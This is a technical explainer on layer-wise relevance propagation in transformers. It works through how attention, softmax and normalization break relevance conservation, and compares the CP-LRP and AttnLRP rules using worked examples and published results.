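# Relevance propagation through attention, layer normalization and softmax in transformers

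## The transformer block, relevance scores and the conservation requirement

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It passes the network's score for one answer backward through the layers, dividing it at each step, until every part of the input has a share. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). The result is a heatmap in which pixels with positive shares count as evidence for the class and pixels with negative shares count as evidence against it. In a language model, the shares go to tokens, the words or word fragments that make up the input.

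Most current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues. The original LRP rules suit layers that add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to each sum. They are not enough for a transformer, which also multiplies computed quantities by one another, rescales vectors and turns scores into proportions.

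### One transformer block

A transformer turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, then passes the vectors through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has two sublayers. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately.

Let the token vectors be the rows of a matrix $X$. Three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value for every token:

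$$Q = XW_Q, \qquad K = XW_K, \qquad V = XW_V.$$

The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key measures how well the two match. Dividing it by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key vector, gives the attention logit $s_{ij}$. The softmax function converts each row of attention logits into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values:

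$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j.$$

For all tokens at once this is $\text{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The matrix of weights $a_{ij}$ is the attention map. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and they suspected that large inputs would push the softmax into regions where its gradient almost vanishes. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask sets the attention logits for later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

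A block runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, and a further matrix $W_O$ combines their outputs. The 2017 model had eight heads. In newer models, several query heads often share one set of keys and values. For example, *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents the training of a 1.6-billion-parameter model in which 16 query heads share four key-value heads.

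The block adds the output of each sublayer to the sublayer's input, an arrangement known as a residual connection. It also normalizes. The 2017 design normalized after the addition, as $\text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Sublayer}(x))$. Current models usually normalize first, and *OPEN-1B* has this layout:

$$h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{RMSNorm}(x)), \qquad y = h + \text{FFN}(\text{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of a token's vector from each component and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. RMSNorm skips the mean and divides by the root mean square. With learned gains $g_i$ and biases $b_i$, the two are

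$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k x_k^2}}.$$

The divisor in either case is the normalization scale. For the vector (1, 7), with gains of 1 and biases of 0, the mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm returns (−1, 1). The root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm returns (0.2, 1.4). Doubling the vector to (2, 14) doubles the scale and leaves both results unchanged. The two functions give the same result when the mean is zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed RMSNorm to reduce computation and measured running times 7 to 64 percent shorter at comparable performance. *OPEN-1B* also applies RMSNorm to the queries and keys, so a backward pass through that model passes through normalization inside attention as well as before it.

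In the 2017 model the feed-forward network was a linear layer, a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and a second linear layer:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\, xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2.$$

Many current models use a gated version, SwiGLU. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) gives it for models in the style of Llama, Meta's open-weight family, with $x$ now a column vector:

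$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,].$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. The linear layers in these models have no bias terms, which makes relevance easier to track. After the last block, the model applies one more normalization and one more linear layer. In the Llama-style models of *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), for instance, these are an RMSNorm and an output layer, which turn the hidden vectors into one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax would turn the logits into probabilities.

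### Choosing a score, and why the attention map does not divide it

Relevance propagation explains a single output number by dividing it among the input tokens. This number is normally the logit of one class for a classifier, or the logit of one candidate for the next token for a language model.

The quantity being explained can also be the difference between two logits. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model might give "are" a higher logit than "is". Explaining the logit of "are" alone mixes the reasons to expect a verb with the reasons to expect a plural one. Taking the difference cancels whatever raises both logits equally. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) explains differences of this kind on about 29,000 sentences, because grammar determines in advance that the verb's subject is the word that should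 matter.

An attention map holds a number for every pair of tokens, but the numbers are the same whichever logit one wants to explain. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *AttnLRP*. They add that attention weights account only for the softmax output and leave out the rest of the model, including the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located much of a language model's factual knowledge. Attention rollout multiplies the maps of successive layers together to trace paths back to the input, but it still omits the values and the feed-forward layers.

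Omitting the values matters because a token's contribution to an attention output is its weight times its transformed value, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds very little. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured both factors in BERT, an early transformer for text, on 992 Wikipedia passages. The separator token that marks the end of a passage received very large weights but contributed little. Across heads and sequences, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its transformed vector was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

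Later models show a similar pattern at the first token of the text, an "attention sink" that receives large attention weights almost regardless of content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the sink's keys and values are unusually short vectors. In five open-weight models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the median length of the sink's value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studied sinks among the image tokens of vision-language models. In models with full attention, these sinks received 29 to 77 percent of the attention within the image but contributed 3 to 16 percent of the length of the output vector.

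Sinks cannot be discounted by rule, because the same study found some that affect the output. In the layers of Gemma-4 that attend only to a window of nearby tokens, image sinks have values of ordinary size, and removing them greatly changes the output's direction. Measuring vector lengths is not enough either, because a long vector may raise the chosen logit, lower it or leave it unchanged.

### Relevance, conservation and the ε-rule

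LRP instead starts from the score being explained and assigns a share of it to each token, neuron or other part of the model. This share is the part's relevance, and it can be negative. A token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of its vector's components.

Conservation is the requirement that the relevance entering a layer from above equals the relevance it passes down. Writing $R_i^{(l)}$ for the relevance of component $i$ at layer $l$, with the input at layer 0 and the score $f(x)$ at the top:

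$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}.$$

Several other attribution methods require only that the input shares sum to the score. LRP requires the shares at every layer to sum to the score. This stricter requirement also helps with diagnosis, because if the total is wrong, one can look for the layer where the error arose.

Conservation alone does not settle who gets what. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, and they were explicit that many decompositions satisfy them, some of them uninformative. The choice of rule at each layer therefore carries much of the weight. For a linear layer the standard choice is the ε-rule, which shares relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. If input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to output $j$, and $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$ is that output, then

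$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j.$$

A small layer shows the rule at work. Take inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$, no biases, and two outputs:

$$y_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2 = 4, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + 3x_2 = 5.$$

Let the score be $f = 2y_1 - y_2 = 3$. The score is linear in the outputs, so $y_1$ has relevance 8 and $y_2$ has relevance −5. The next step down uses ε = 0.

| | Share of $y_1$'s relevance | Share of $y_2$'s relevance | Total |
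|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (6/4) × 8 = 12 | (2/5) × (−5) = −2 | 10 |
| $x_2$ | (−2/4) × 8 = −4 | (3/5) × (−5) = −3 | −7 |
| Sum | 8 | −5 | 3 |

The relevances still sum to 3. One input's relevance exceeds the whole score because the other's is negative. Substituting the first layer into the score gives $f = 5x_1 - 7x_2$, whose terms, 10 and −7, are the relevances in the table. They also match the leave-one-out scores, the changes in output when one input is removed. For example, setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 3 to −7, a drop of 10. This agreement is not guaranteed for nonlinear networks, but *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that it holds for purely linear networks in general.

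A conserving rule can mislead. If the score of 3 in the same example is divided in proportion to the absolute sizes of the terms, 10 and 7, the inputs receive about 1.76 and 1.24. These shares add up to 3, but $x_2$ now appears to support a score that it lowers. Bach and colleagues used a rule of this type as their warning example.

Bias terms can absorb relevance before it reaches the tokens. If $y_1$ has a bias of 1, it equals 5, the score rises to 5 and the relevance of $y_1$ rises to 10. Of that 10, $x_1$ receives 12, $x_2$ receives −4 and the bias keeps 2 as absorbed relevance. Achtibat and colleagues treat a bias as an extra neuron with an activation of one, so they count its share as preserved. The token scores still add up to less than the logit here, and with a bias of the opposite sign they would add up to more. Models with bias-free linear layers avoid this source of discrepancy.

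The stabilizer ε, which is there for outputs close to zero, also absorbs relevance. If an output of 0.01 comes from contributions of 6 and −5.99, the shares without a stabilizer are 600 and −599 times the incoming relevance. A small ε limits such ratios and barely changes other shares, but a large one distorts all of them. In the layer above without biases, setting ε to 1 would make the denominator for $y_1$ 5 instead of 4, and the stabilizer would absorb 1.6 of its 8 units of relevance.

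### Gradient × input as a propagation rule

There is an older and simpler attribution, gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the derivative of the score with respect to it. It needs one ordinary backward pass and no special rules. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, start from the fact that it is also a form of relevance propagation. Let $x_i$ be the inputs of any layer and $y_j$ its outputs, and define relevance on both sides as gradient × input:

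$$R(x_i) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad R(y_j) = y_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

The chain rule connects the two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Multiply both sides by $x_i$, and replace $\partial f/\partial y_j$ by $R(y_j)/y_j$, which is the definition of $R(y_j)$ rearranged. The result takes relevance at the top of the layer to relevance at the bottom:

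$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}\,R(y_j),$$

with 0/0 counted as 0. In a linear layer $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ is just the weight $w_{ij}$, and the formula becomes the ε-rule with ε = 0. Arras and colleagues prove this equivalence and point out a practical benefit: the gradient computation contains no fraction, so it needs no stabilizer. In the small layer above, the derivatives of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 5 and −7, and multiplying by the inputs gives 10 and −7 again.

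The formula also yields a test for conservation. Summing it over the inputs shows that each output passes down exactly the relevance it received if

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i} = y_j.$$

The formula conserves relevance through a linear layer without bias and through a ReLU. It doubles the relevance through a product of two inputs, $y = x_1 x_2$, because $\sum_i x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i = 2x_1x_2 = 2y$. It also fails to conserve relevance in attention, which contains products, and in normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. Most repairs for transformers keep the formula's form but replace the derivative $\partial y_j/\partial x_i$ with something else.

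### A two-token example

The smallest attention computation that shows the difficulty has one query, two tokens and scalar values. The attention logits are $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) for token A and 0 for token B. Exponentiating them gives 3 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 4, gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

| | Attention logit | Exponential | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
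| Token A | $\ln 3$ | 3 | 0.75 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Token B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | | 4 | 1 | | 3.5 |

The output, 3.5, is the score to explain. The values 4 and 2 contribute to it directly, and the attention logits affect it through the weights. If both logits were 0, each token would have a weight of 0.5 and the output would be 3.

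## Holding attention weights and the normalization scale constant

Ali and colleagues calculated how far gradient × input departs from conservation in normalization and attention. Normalization loses nearly all the relevance it receives, and attention passes on too much or too little, depending on how the attention logits align with the values. To correct this, they treat the normalization scale and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass. Later papers call the method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

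### How normalization removes relevance

In practice LayerNorm adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the variance so that it never divides by zero. (This $\epsilon$ is part of the model and is unrelated to the stabilizer in the ε-rule.) Leaving aside the learned gains and biases, the layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ and then divides by the scale $s$:

$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i - \mu, \qquad y_j = \frac{\tilde{x}_j}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\epsilon + \text{Var}}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \tilde{x}_k^2.$$

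Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so it conserves relevance. The division is the problem. Each component $\tilde{x}_i$ appears in the numerator of its own output and also in the scale that divides every output, which gives the derivative two terms:

$$\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} = \frac{\delta_{ij}}{s} - \frac{\tilde{x}_i\,\tilde{x}_j}{N s^3},$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. To pass the conservation test, the derivatives times the inputs should sum to $y_j$. Instead they give

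$$\sum_i \tilde{x}_i\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial \tilde{x}_i} = \frac{\tilde{x}_j}{s} - \frac{\tilde{x}_j}{s}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}}{s^2} = y_j\left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\epsilon + \text{Var}}\right).$$

Every output passes down the same fraction of its relevance, so the totals obey the same equation:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}}{\epsilon + \text{Var}}\right)\sum_j R(y_j).$$

The fraction in brackets equals $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \text{Var})$. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, which Achtibat and colleagues give as a commonly used value, about one millionth of the relevance remains. The same derivation holds for RMSNorm, with the mean square in place of the variance.

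Summed over all inputs, gradient × input measures how fast the output changes when every input grows in the same proportion. Doubling a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged except for the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, so this rate is almost zero, which causes the collapse.

Individual scores can still be large. For example, if $x = (3, 1, -1)$ and we ignore $\epsilon$, the mean is 1, the centred vector is (2, 0, −2), the standard deviation is about 1.633, and the output is (1.225, 0, −1.225). The table shows two explanations of the first output, 1.225, with the leave-one-out scores for comparison.

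| | Full gradients | Scale held constant | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 3$ | 0.306 | 1.225 | 1.225 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | −0.204 | −0.204 | −0.148 |
| $x_3 = -1$ | −0.102 | 0.204 | −0.112 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.225 | 0.965 |

With full gradients, $x_1$ is credited with only a quarter of the output, although it produces most of it. Raising $x_1$ increases the output by 0.408 per unit through the numerator, but it also spreads the vector out, and the larger scale lowers the output by 0.306 per unit. Multiplying the remaining 0.102 by $x_1 = 3$ gives the score in the table.

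A heatmap made from the first column would look normal, because it still has a highest-scoring component. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, found this problem in vision transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to local windows. Existing LRP methods had no rules for some of these models' layers, so extending the methods meant using ordinary gradients there. In five such architectures, the total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several-fold. The maps still located the object in the image, so a localization test cannot detect the error, but adding up the scores can.

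### Freezing the scale

The repair keeps $s$ at the value it had in the forward pass and treats it as a constant. LayerNorm then becomes a linear layer, and the ε-rule with ε = 0 gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac{1}{N})}{\sum_k x_k\,(\delta_{kj} - \frac{1}{N})}\,R(y_j).$$

The scale appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the example, the centred first component is $2 = 3 \cdot \frac{2}{3} - 1 \cdot \frac{1}{3} + 1 \cdot \frac{1}{3}$. Dividing the three terms by 2 gives shares of 1, −1/6 and 1/6, and multiplying these by 1.225 gives the middle column of the table. The third input has a positive score because its value of −1 lowers the mean, which leaves $x_1$ further above it.

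RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, so the rule reduces to the identity rule, $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$, which gives each component the relevance of its normalized version. In LayerNorm, the identity rule covers only the division, and subtracting the mean still requires the formula above. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) approximates both kinds of normalization by an identity mapping. Applying this approximation to all of LayerNorm would give all 1.225 to $x_1$ in the example. This conserves the total relevance but ignores how the other two inputs affect the mean.

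Ali and colleagues define $N$ in their 2022 rule as the number of tokens in the input sequence. Standard LayerNorm takes its mean and variance over the components of one token's vector, so $N$ should be the length of that vector, which is 768 in BERT-base. Code that followed the printed definition would move relevance between tokens, even though LayerNorm never mixes them. The proof still holds because it applies to any set of numbers the layer averages over. Implementers can avoid the problem by freezing the scale inside the model's own normalization code.

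### The Taylor expansion at zero

Ali and colleagues described their rules as ad hoc and designed to conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues later derived the normalization rule from deep Taylor decomposition, which replaces each layer with a linear approximation around a reference point and assigns relevance according to the linear terms. If the reference point is the input itself, the result is gradient × input, and the constant term of the approximation absorbs nearly all the relevance.

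They moved the reference point to zero instead. Write the normalization as $y_i = x_i/g(x)$, where $g$ is the scale, and assume for simplicity that the mean is zero. The derivative of $y_i$ with respect to any other component contains the factor $x_i$, so it vanishes at zero. Only the derivative with respect to $x_i$ itself remains, and it equals $1/g(0)$:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{g(0)} + b_i.$$

The term $b_i$ collects the approximation error. Since $x_i$ is the only input left in the expansion, Achtibat and colleagues count $b_i$ as part of its contribution. All of $y_i$'s relevance then goes to $x_i$, which is the identity rule.

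This derivation places the rule within an established framework but adds little independent support for it. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ under the square root, the slope at zero is 1,000. The centred component of 2 in the example would therefore have a linear term of 2,000, but the actual output is 1.225, so the error term is about −1,999. That error term depends on every component of the vector through $g(x)$, so assigning it to $x_i$ alone amounts to the same decision as freezing the scale.

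The better arguments for the rule are that it conserves relevance and works in tests. In Ali and colleagues' own benchmark, freezing the scale alone produced most of the improvement over gradient × input, and also freezing the attention weights added a little more.

### The surplus in attention

In attention, gradient × input sends relevance to the values and also, through the attention weights, to the queries and keys.

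The values by themselves already receive the correct total. The derivative of $o_i$ with respect to $v_j$ is $a_{ij}$, so the relevance that reaches the values from $o_i$ is

$$\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i} = o_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i} = R(o_i).$$

Whatever reaches the queries and keys comes on top of this. To find out how much that is, start with the attention logits. Raising $s_{ik}$ increases the weight on token $k$ and lowers all the other weights in the row, so the output moves toward $v_k$ at the rate $a_{ik}(v_k - o_i)$. Multiplying by the logit and summing over the tokens gives

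$$\sum_k s_{ik}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{ik}} = \sum_k a_{ik}\,s_{ik}\,(v_k - o_i)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i} = \text{Cov}_i(s, v)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}.$$

The covariance treats the attention weights in row $i$ as probabilities. It is positive when the tokens with high logits also have high values.

Each logit is itself a product of a query and a key, and gradient × input credits the full amount to both factors of a product. The surplus therefore doubles:

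$$\sum R(v) + \sum R(q) + \sum R(k) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(s, v)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial o_i}.$$

Ali and colleagues state the result for logits and inputs that average to zero under the attention weights. Their appendix also gives a general version with two extra terms. Each term equals the covariance whatever the averages are, so the result holds without the zero-average assumption.

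In the two-token example from the previous section, the logits are $\ln 3$ and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the values are 4 and 2. The weighted average of the logits is 0.824, the weighted average of logit times value is 3.296, and the output is 3.5. The covariance is $3.296 - 0.824 \times 3.5 = 0.412$.

| Recipient | Gradient × input | Attention weights held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Value of token A | 3.00 | 3.0 |
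| Value of token B | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Query | 0.41 | 0 |
| Key of token A | 0.41 | 0 |
| Key of token B | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 4.32 | 3.5 |

The gradient × input scores add up to 4.32 for an output of 3.5, about 24 percent too much. If the two values are swapped, the output is 2.5, the covariance is −0.412 and the scores add up to only 1.68. These errors distort comparisons between heads by overstating the importance of heads that give more weight to tokens with high values and understating the importance of those that give more weight to tokens with low values. Ali and colleagues expect a nonzero covariance in most cases, since the logits and the values are computed from the same token vectors.

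### Freezing the attention weights

If the weights $a_{ij}$ are constants, the attention output is a linear function of the values, and the ε-rule with ε = 0 applies to each component of the vectors:

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,v_j}{o_i}\,R(o_i).$$

This gives 3 and 0.5 in the example, which are the two terms of the weighted sum. The queries and keys receive nothing.

The idea was used in recurrent networks before it was applied to transformers. Recurrent networks read text one token at a time and contain many products of a gate (a number that controls how much passes through) and a signal. Arras and colleagues point out that researchers had already used a "signal-take-all" rule for these networks, which gives all of a product's relevance to the signal. In attention, the weights act as gates and the values as signals.

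Arras and colleagues also prove that neither repair needs a special backward pass. For a product $z = g\,u$ of a gate and a signal, with the gate held constant, the derivative with respect to the signal is $g$. Gradient × input then assigns the signal

$$R(u) = u\,g\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z} = R(z),$$

and it assigns zero to the gate, whose derivative is zero by construction. A normalization layer with a constant scale is linear, and gradient × input already matches the ε-rule with ε = 0 in linear layers. CP-LRP is therefore ordinary gradient × input on a model in which the attention weights and normalization scales count as constants. The predictions stay the same, and the change takes a few lines of code. It also saves work: on a set of movie reviews, Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient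 × input.

A test of conservation on two trained transformers, one for classifying the sentiment of movie reviews and one for classifying handwritten digits, compared each example's output score with the sum of the relevances at the input. The CP-LRP sums followed the scores closely. The gradient × input sums did not, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with the scores.

Ali and colleagues attribute the small discrepancies that remained under CP-LRP to biases in the linear layers. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations, including the one for CP-LRP, used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the activation function in the feed-forward network. The missing rule may also have contributed to the discrepancies, because smooth activation functions do not conserve relevance under plain gradients.

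### What the constants leave out

In the prompt "Ann has a cat. Ben has a dog. Ben's pet is a", one head might find the answer by using the second "Ben" to form a query that matches the position of "dog". Replacing that "Ben" with "Ann" would change the answer to "cat". With frozen attention weights, however, propagation assigns the head's relevance to the value at "dog" and none to the query that selected it. "Ben" may still receive relevance by other routes, such as the residual connection or the values in other heads, but it receives none for directing this head's attention to "dog".

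The queries and keys therefore receive zero relevance by convention, which should not be taken as evidence that they did not matter. Achtibat and colleagues object that this convention makes the explanation less faithful and rules out any analysis of the components that compute queries and keys.

In the two-token example, relevance computed with frozen weights measures the effect of setting a token's value to zero while keeping both weights. Doing this to token B lowers the output from 3.5 to 3, which matches B's relevance of +0.5. If token B is deleted altogether, the softmax gives all the weight to token A and the output rises to 4, so B's leave-one-out score is −0.5. Token A has a relevance of 3 and a leave-one-out score of 1.5. Restoring the full gradient does not correct the sign of B's relevance, because B's logit is zero, so its key receives a score of zero and B keeps its 0.5.

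Freezing the scale has a similar drawback. In the normalization example, removing $x_3$ reduces the vector's spread and raises the first output from 1.225 to 1.336. The leave-one-out score is therefore −0.112, but with the scale frozen, $x_3$ gets a score of +0.204. Full gradients give the correct sign for $x_3$ but badly underestimate $x_1$. The omission usually matters less in real models. In a vector of 768 components, one of typical size supplies about 1/768 of the variance, so removing it barely changes the scale. A component far larger than the others can still dominate the scale, and CP-LRP does not account for that influence.

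### The case for frozen attention weights

The conservation argument for holding attention weights constant is that the relevance assigned to the values already adds up to the full output. A method that also assigns relevance to the queries and keys must either assign less to the values or give up exact conservation, and it needs a rule for dividing the relevance.

Stability is a second advantage. Achtibat and colleagues compared four treatments of the softmax in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as it answered a question about the 1922 Everest expedition. Two older treatments, which propagate relevance through the softmax and conserve it exactly, produced scores as large as $10^{15}$ in magnitude. With CP-LRP and with AttnLRP, their own method, the scores stayed between −4 and 4. CP-LRP gave a lot of relevance to the start-of-text marker and to irrelevant words, while AttnLRP scored the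 correct token highest. This is only one example, so it illustrates the complaint about faithfulness but does not settle it.

Their broader tests favour AttnLRP. On a question-answering dataset, they checked how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer. AttnLRP was ahead by 3 percentage points on Flan-T5-XL and by 46 on Mixtral 8x7b. Mixtral also has a softmax that routes tokens to different feed-forward networks, which contain products of their own. Achtibat and colleagues attribute much of the Mixtral gap to these extra parts, so the 46 points do not measure the effect of freezing attention weights alone.

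### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

You et al. compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP to test whether sending relevance through the softmax helps or hurts. They correlated each method's token scores for BERT with leave-one-out scores, obtained by masking one token at a time. On short movie reviews the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews it was 0.26 and 0.25, respectively.

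The suspected source of the error is the linear approximation of the softmax. When several logits are large but similar, the attention weights look flat and the local derivative carries little information, even though removing one of the tokens could change the output greatly. Freezing the weights in one layer at a time, to locate the error, produced the largest gains in the middle and later layers. On the short reviews, the gains peaked around layers 6 and 10 of 12. AttnLRP's treatment may work better in earlier layers.

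These results give only limited support for freezing. The two methods also differ in how they divide the product of weights and values, so the comparison does not isolate the softmax. You et al. tested only one pretrained transformer, and they acknowledge that masking tokens can create inputs unlike those the model was trained on.

Arras and colleagues got mixed results when they counted how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens in their subject-verb agreement sentences belonged to the verb's subject. CP-LRP did slightly better than AttnLRP on the small GPT-2 model, at 74 percent against 71. It did worse on the smaller BERT model, at 69 against 78, and much worse on Llama-3.2-1B, at 69 against 88. The order was the same for the larger model in each family. The best method on GPT-2 was ALTI-Logit, which also holds the attention weights and the normalization scale constant but does not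 trace relevance back through the feed-forward networks. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking depends on the model family.

LRP with frozen terms has also predicted the effects of interventions inside a model well. In activation patching, researchers replace one component's output with its output on a different prompt and measure the change in the prediction. Repeating this for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the changes from gradients. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces those gradients with LRP coefficients, using both frozen terms along with other rules for activation functions and gates. The estimates were tested on 100 pairs of prompts that required the model to identify the recipient of an object. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the measured effects was 0.006 using gradients and 0.956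 using LRP coefficients. The experiment compares a whole set of rules with plain gradients, so it does not show how much the frozen attention weights contributed or whether AttnLRP would do better.

Holding the normalization scale constant is less disputed than holding the attention weights constant. AttnLRP does it, as do later methods that propagate relevance through the softmax. Support for freezing the attention weights depends more on the application and is strongest for vision models. Achtibat and colleagues, who developed AttnLRP, recommend bypassing the softmax in vision transformers when speed matters, because they found little loss of faithfulness on standard architectures and because the softmax adds noise to the gradients.

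Two vision methods from 2026 do the same. Nishankar and colleagues apply the CP-LRP attention rule to several families of vision transformer, including some with windowed attention. DAVE, by Wróbel and colleagues, holds the attention weights and the LayerNorm statistics fixed and propagates relevance only through the values, according to *Playing the network backward* (2026).

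## Sending relevance through the softmax and the attention products

AttnLRP holds the normalization scale constant, as CP-LRP does, but it also propagates relevance to the attention weights. The backward pass through an attention head then has three steps: from the output to the attention weights and values, from the weights through the softmax to the logits, and from the logits to the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues derive a rule for each step.

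### Splitting the product of weights and values

Each component $p$ of token $i$'s attention output is a sum of products:

$$o_{ip} = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_{jp}.$$

The ε-rule assumes that one factor in each product is a fixed weight, but here both factors depend on the input. One could apply the rule twice, holding the values fixed to score the attention weights and then holding the attention weights fixed to score the values. Each application distributes all of the output's relevance, so the total doubles. In the two-token example, the attention weights would receive 3 and 0.5, and so would the values, for a total of 7 from an output of 3.5. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) proves that the rule with ε = 0 does not conserve relevance in matrix products, and rescales the two sets of scores so that they add up to the output's relevance.

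AttnLRP instead handles the sum and the products separately. Summing the terms $a_{ij}v_{jp}$ is a linear operation with weights of one, so the ε-rule gives each term its proportional share of the relevance. Each term is a product of two numbers, and Achtibat and colleagues give each factor half of the term's relevance. They derive this equal split in two ways.

One is a Taylor expansion. The derivative of $av$ with respect to $a$ is $v$, and the derivative with respect to $v$ is $a$. A linear approximation around the actual values therefore contains the product twice, once for each factor, and needs a constant of $-av$ to come out right:

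$$av = \underbrace{v\cdot a}_{\text{from } a} + \underbrace{a\cdot v}_{\text{from } v} - av.$$

Splitting the constant evenly between the two factors gives each $av/2$. Dropping the constant and rescaling the two linear terms so they sum to $av$ gives the same result.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, also gives an equal split. It switches the factors one at a time from a baseline to their actual values and averages the change each factor makes over all possible orders. If the baseline is zero, the product stays at zero until the last factor is switched on. Each of $N$ factors comes last in $1/N$ of the orders, so each gets $1/N$ of the credit, or half for two factors.

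Combining the two steps gives the rule for the whole matrix product:

$$R(a_{ij}) = \sum_p \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip}), \qquad R(v_{jp}) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\,v_{jp}}{2\,o_{ip} + \varepsilon}\,R(o_{ip}),$$

where ε takes the sign of $o_{ip}$. The first sum runs over components because one attention weight multiplies a whole value vector. The second runs over query tokens because several of them can draw on the same value. In the two-token example, the values get 1.5 and 0.25, half of what CP-LRP gives them, and the attention weights get the same amounts.

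The equal split depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline for token A's attention weight is 0.5, the weight it would have if both logits were equal, while the baseline for its value stays at zero. Switching on the value first adds 2, and switching on the weight then adds 1. In the other order, the weight adds nothing and the value adds 3. Averaged over both orders, the value contributes 2.5 and the weight 0.5, instead of 1.5 each. Also, a row of attention weights can never equal an all-zero baseline, since the weights always sum to 1.

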